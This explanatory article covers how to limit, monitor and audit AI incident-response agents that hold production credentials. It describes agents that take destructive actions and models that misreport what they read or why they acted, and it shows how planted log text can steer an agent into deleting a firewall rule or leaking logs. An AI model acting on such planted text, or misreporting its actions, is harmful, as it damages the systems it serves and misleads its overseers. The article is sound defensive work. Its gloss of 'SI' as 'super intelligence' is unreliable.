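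Exact approvals also slow an agent that has gone wrong. A misled agent that can otherwise make dozens of changes in a minute has to wait after each one, which gives the engineer a chance to see the effect before the next request.

These benefits depend on requests being rare enough for the engineer to read each one. A company can drop approval for changes that are easy to undo and do little harm, such as restarting one of a program's ten running copies. The engineer can then focus on changes that could expose data or take the service down, where spending a few minutes reading the original log entries may be worth the extra downtime.

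## How should the credentials be stored, limited and monitored?

A company should issue the agent a new credential for each investigation, set the credential to expire within minutes, and keep the secret where the model can't read it. Each investigation should run in its own container, and the agent should have separate identities for test and production. These measures mainly limit theft and the spread of damage. An agent that is manipulated or makes a mistake can still misuse its own credentials, so the company also needs logs that the agent can't edit and backups that it can't delete.

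### Fifteen minutes or a standing key

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency, warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds one can use it. A standing key works until someone cancels it, but a short-lived token expires by itself, so one found in last week's log can't be used if it expired the same day.

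Suppose a thief copies a credential that has time $L$ left to run. The company takes time $D$ to notice and $V$ to cancel it. The thief can use it for

$$\min(L,\; D + V)$$

If a company takes six hours to notice that a credential was stolen and another 30 minutes to cancel it, the thief can use a standing key for six and a half hours. A token that expires after 15 minutes limits the thief to that time even if nobody notices the theft, whereas a standing key would keep working.

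InfoQ's practitioners use HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores secrets and issues credentials. At the start of an investigation, the agent's container authenticates to Vault with its Kubernetes service account token. Vault then issues credentials that become invalid when the investigation ends. In the team's sample configuration, Kubernetes stops every investigation after 15 minutes.

Some of the team's keys may last longer than that. The team replaces the key for the language model's API by updating Vault, and the next investigation uses the new key. This suggests that successive investigations share one key, and that a thief could use a copy until the team replaces the key.

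Fifteen minutes is also long enough for software to do damage, given that the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. An attacker who steers the agent through planted text doesn't need to steal a token, because the agent gets a new one for every investigation. An agent that runs fifty 15-minute investigations a day, one after another, has a valid token for twelve and a half hours.

An agent needs a way to renew its token during a long investigation. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* describes a broker, a service that issues a token for one task and lets the agent extend the token's lifetime but never its permissions. The broker logs each renewal and limits the number of renewals.

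The length of a user's login session also matters. According to AWS, people who sign in to DevOps Agent's web app through its main login service get sessions of up to 12 hours by default, though customers can shorten them. Someone who stole an engineer's session could question the agent for hours, even if the agent's own tokens expire quickly.

### A proxy that holds the secret

InfoQ's design puts the credentials inside the agent's container, so anyone who takes over the container can use them. The team warns that this could open a company's entire operational stack. A credential proxy, a separate program between the agent and the services it uses, keeps the secrets out of that container:

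1. The agent sends a request without a secret, for example for the checkout service's recent errors. Network rules let it connect only to the proxy.
2. The proxy identifies the agent and compares the request with a list of allowed destinations and operations.
3. The proxy adds the secret and forwards the request.
4. The service replies, and the proxy passes the answer back after removing any copy of the secret.

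The model never receives the secret, so it can't paste it into a ticket or be tricked into revealing it. If the proxy also discards any credential the agent supplies, the agent can't use a password it finds in a log.

But a steered agent can misuse a credential without knowing the secret. Suppose a planted log entry convinces the agent that a firewall rule is blocking customers. The agent sends a request to delete the rule, the proxy attaches a valid credential, and the firewall removes the rule. The proxy can check which agent sent the request, but it can't detect that a stranger's text prompted it.

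Limiting the operations an agent can perform matters as much as hiding the credential from it. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* places enforcement in the network and the software around the model, never in the prompt. The list of allowed operations needs care, because a proxy that treated every HTTP GET request as harmless would have let through the command sessions that Kubernetes used to allow under the "get" permission.

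A proxy also concentrates risk, because it holds every secret in one place. It should run under its own identity, and the agent should have no permission to change the proxy's list or read its memory.

### One container per investigation

InfoQ's team first ran its agent as a long-running service that handled several investigations at once. Investigations that used too much memory disrupted others in the same pod, and stuck investigations held resources that others needed. The team now runs each investigation in its own Kubernetes Job, a container that runs one task and then ends. Starting a Job takes two to five seconds, which is short compared with the 90 seconds to 15 minutes an investigation takes.

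Each Job has its own processor and memory limits, its own log and a fresh copy of the software. A false diagnosis that the agent reads during one Job won't carry over to the next in temporary files, but it can persist in a knowledge base that both Jobs read.

The team also restricts outgoing connections. Until the repair stage, its network policy allows connections only to the approved data sources, as a group. The policy then adds the systems that the agent may repair. These limits stop an agent manipulated by an attacker from sending customer logs to the attacker's server. The agent could still leak the logs through a permitted service, for example by putting them in a ticket that outsiders can read.

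### Test, production and Agent Spaces

An agent that works on test systems should have an identity with no production permissions. If it confuses the two environments, production rejects the request. A single identity for both would make the agent's judgment the main safeguard against that mistake.

On AWS, the Agent Space is the main security boundary. In a guide to production use, AWS recommends dividing spaces the way a company divides on-call duty and keeping production separate. In its example, a shop has three production accounts in a space called "EcommerceProd" and two staging and development accounts in "EcommerceNonProd". However, the guide's sample code connects production, development and test accounts to the same space, so a customer who copies it will lose the recommended separation.

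Agent Spaces also share some outside connections. A customer registers GitHub once per AWS account, and every Agent Space in that account uses the same login. Each space then selects the repositories it may use. Because the login covers both test and production repositories, test and production spaces in the same account depend on AWS's software to keep their repositories apart. Creating the two spaces in separate AWS accounts, each with its own limited GitHub login, would separate them more strongly.

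AWS describes how a few engineers can use shared templates to manage more than 1,000 spaces. The templates keep settings consistent, but an overly broad role in a template would apply to every space built from it.

### Evidence for each step towards autonomy

InfoQ's practitioners set these conditions for moving an agent up through their four stages:

| Step | Minimum sample | Required results |
|---|---|---|
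| From shadow mode to advice | 100 incidents in at least three domains | More than 95% of diagnoses correct, no attempted unsafe action |
| From advice to approved repairs | 150 incidents | Engineers agree with more than 90% of diagnoses and accept more than 80% with minimal edits, no recommendation outside the agent's scope |
| From approved repairs to acting alone | 100 repairs | More than 99% succeed, fewer than 1% need undoing, more than 95% of escalations correct, two managers sign off |

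The two managers are the operations lead and the platform owner, who bear different risks if the agent fails. "Minimal edits" means the engineer may change the wording or the supporting evidence, but not the type of cause or repair.

The agent returns to the previous stage if its accuracy over 30 days falls below 92%, if engineers have to undo more than 2% of its repairs, or if it acts outside its permitted scope.

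The first condition is demanding, since the best agent in *SREGym* diagnosed only 72.6% of faults correctly. InfoQ's account does not report how the team's own agent performed against these thresholds. The samples are also small, so an agent that gets 96 out of 100 diagnoses right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 90% to 99%. Similarly, an agent that completes 100 repairs without a failure could have a true failure rate of about 3%, so the team could promote an agent that already exceeds the 2% limit for demotion.

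Better evidence would depend on the stage. Before the agent advises anyone, the company should test it on past incidents with known causes, adding false diagnoses to some of the logs to see how it responds to an attack. Before the agent makes approved repairs, the company should compare its diagnoses with the causes engineers established after each incident. An engineer's agreement during the incident is weaker evidence, because a convincing explanation may have misled the engineer too.

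Before the agent acts alone, the company should count each type of repair separately. A hundred successful restarts are little evidence that the agent can safely clear a cache. InfoQ's team already stores the credentials for these two repairs in separate parts of Vault, so it could let the agent restart pods alone while engineers still approve every cache clearance.

The team maintains twelve sets of permissions, one for each of four stages in each environment (development, staging and production). It keeps them in files that colleagues review and uses a tool called ArgoCD to find differences between those files and the running cluster. If an administrator broadens the agent's role during an outage and forgets to narrow it again, ArgoCD should detect and reverse the change.

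### What an audit record must contain

After an incident, investigators need to connect a change in production to the request and the evidence that led to it. Four questions determine what the record should hold:

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | The person's verified login or the alarm's identifier, and the original request |
| What did the agent read? | Each query, its source and time, and an identifier for every entry returned |
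| Which identity acted? | The agent's identity, the credential it used, the exact operation, the resource and the result |
| Who approved? | The approver's login, the request they saw, the time, and how often the agent used the approval |

The last count matters because an agent that retries a step or restarts after a crash may use one approval several times, as Shah and Kathrotia point out. They also recommend that the software around the model write the records, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

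Every entry should carry the investigation's identifier too. InfoQ's team gave all its investigations a single Vault identity because separate ones seemed too much work. The team now says it would give each investigation its own identity from the start, so that it could tell which credentials each investigation had received.

Shah and Kathrotia tested how much the extra detail helps in 120 runs with deliberate faults. A log of tool calls identified the step where the problem began in 16.7% of runs, compared with 98.3% for their full record. They designed the record around the same kinds of fault, so the second figure probably overstates how well the record works. That figure fell to 48.3% when they removed the links between each piece of text and its source, which suggests that what the agent read is the most valuable part of the record. The records averaged only about 500 bytes each, but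 they store fingerprints of long texts instead of copies, so a company also has to keep the original logs for as long as it may need to investigate.

On AWS, the agent's permanent journal records its reasoning, while CloudTrail records API calls, including who sent a request to the agent, when, and from which network address.

Each log can contain evidence that the other lacks. If an operator approves a harmful route change after the agent has relied on a log entry planted by a stranger, the change looks like any other approved change in CloudTrail, and only the journal can show that the agent used that entry. If a thief copies the agent's credential and uses it from another computer, the journal will contain nothing about it, but CloudTrail can record the calls. A company should therefore look for API calls under the agent's identity that match no entry in the journal.

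An agent's own log can also be too vague. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a research agent that gave a user false information. Its log showed that the false text probably came from the knowledge base but not which file was poisoned, leaving 1,518 places in the code where the text could have entered. The paper's tool narrowed these to one, but it needs the agent's source code and doesn't cover agents whose model chooses each next step, which include incident agents. Recording an identifier for every document and log entry would be simpler.

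The agent should also be unable to erase evidence of its actions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national agencies, recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. InfoQ's sample role for repairs partly breaks this rule by letting the agent delete Kubernetes events, the cluster's short records of what happened to its pods.

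Some monitoring has to happen while the agent is still working. InfoQ's team counts each time the agent forms and tests a hypothesis as one round. It stops a simple investigation after eight rounds and a complex one after fifteen, or earlier if the agent has taken twice as many rounds as nearly all successful investigations need. An engineer then receives the evidence collected so far. Repeated RBAC refusals should also trigger an alert, since they may mean that someone is steering the agent or that its role is too narrow.

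### Revocation and protected backups

Shutting down the agent doesn't cancel a credential that someone has already copied. A company has to cancel it with the service that issued it, replace any standing keys the agent could read, and then test the old credentials to confirm they fail. Cline deleted the wrong token, and could have caught the mistake with such a test.

The speed of revocation depends on the platform. In Kubernetes, removing a role binding takes effect on the next request, because the API server checks permissions on every request. On AWS, a temporary session continues even after an administrator changes who may take on the role, so the administrator must also deny permissions to existing sessions.

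Descope, which sells identity software, writes that organisations rarely have a built-in way to revoke a rogue agent's access quickly. A company can prepare by listing each of the agent's credentials, where to revoke it and who may do so. A timed drill would then give a realistic value for $V$ in the formula above.

Revocation can't restore deleted data, so the company also needs backups beyond the agent's reach. The agent's identity should have no permission to:

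- delete a backup or shorten the time for which the company keeps it
- stop or change the backup schedule
- delete the key that decrypts the backups

The safest arrangement is a backup copy of the database in a separate cloud account where the agent has no role, with a lock that prevents even production administrators from deleting it early. The lock and the separate account protect the copy even if the agent finds an administrator's credential for the production account. Snapshots under the same control as the database offer much less protection. At DataTalks.Club, Terraform deleted both the database and its snapshots.

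If the company backs up its data every six hours, it can still lose up to six hours of data, and customers have to wait while engineers restore the rest. Engineers can find out how long that takes and whether the backup works by practicing a restoration.

### What official and standards bodies advise

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, recommends a separate identity for each agent, narrow tokens for each task, and temporary credentials that "expire immediately after use". These recommendations appear in passages that Descope quotes from OWASP's top ten risks for agentic applications (OWASP, 2025). The rule on expiry is stricter than InfoQ's design, in which a credential can remain valid until the investigation ends.

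The six agencies, from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published their guidance on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). It is the most detailed official advice on agent privileges so far. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and a register should list every approved agent so that systems can refuse all others. Credentials should expire when the job ends, and for high-impact actions the agent should get a credential only when it needs one. An agent should never change its own privileges, and people should decide in advance which actions need approval.

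The agencies leave operators to set most of the numbers. They recommend short-lived credentials without giving a maximum lifetime, and increasing autonomy in phases without saying how many successful repairs justify moving to the next phase. They also want companies to prioritise reversibility, but they don't discuss backups that an agent can't delete.

They also advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". An agent that repairs production systems hardly fits that description, and even one that only reads production logs may see sensitive data. A company that followed this advice strictly would not use incident agents for much of the work that vendors sell them for.

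NIST is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly ask questions, such as how to give an agent only the privileges it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, how to revoke its keys, and how to make its logs tamper-proof. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

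NIST's later blog post is firmer on a few points. It tells companies to give agents their own credentials instead of letting them use a person's, and to restrict each token to the service it's meant for. It also recommends tying tokens to a private key, so that a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Like the six agencies, NIST doesn't suggest how long credentials should last.

NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the page for NIST's project ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), lists a summary of the responses and a collection of resources, and is still open for comments. Booth and colleagues plan to follow these with a practice guide based on set-ups that NIST builds in its laboratories. The guide could give operators tested configurations to copy.
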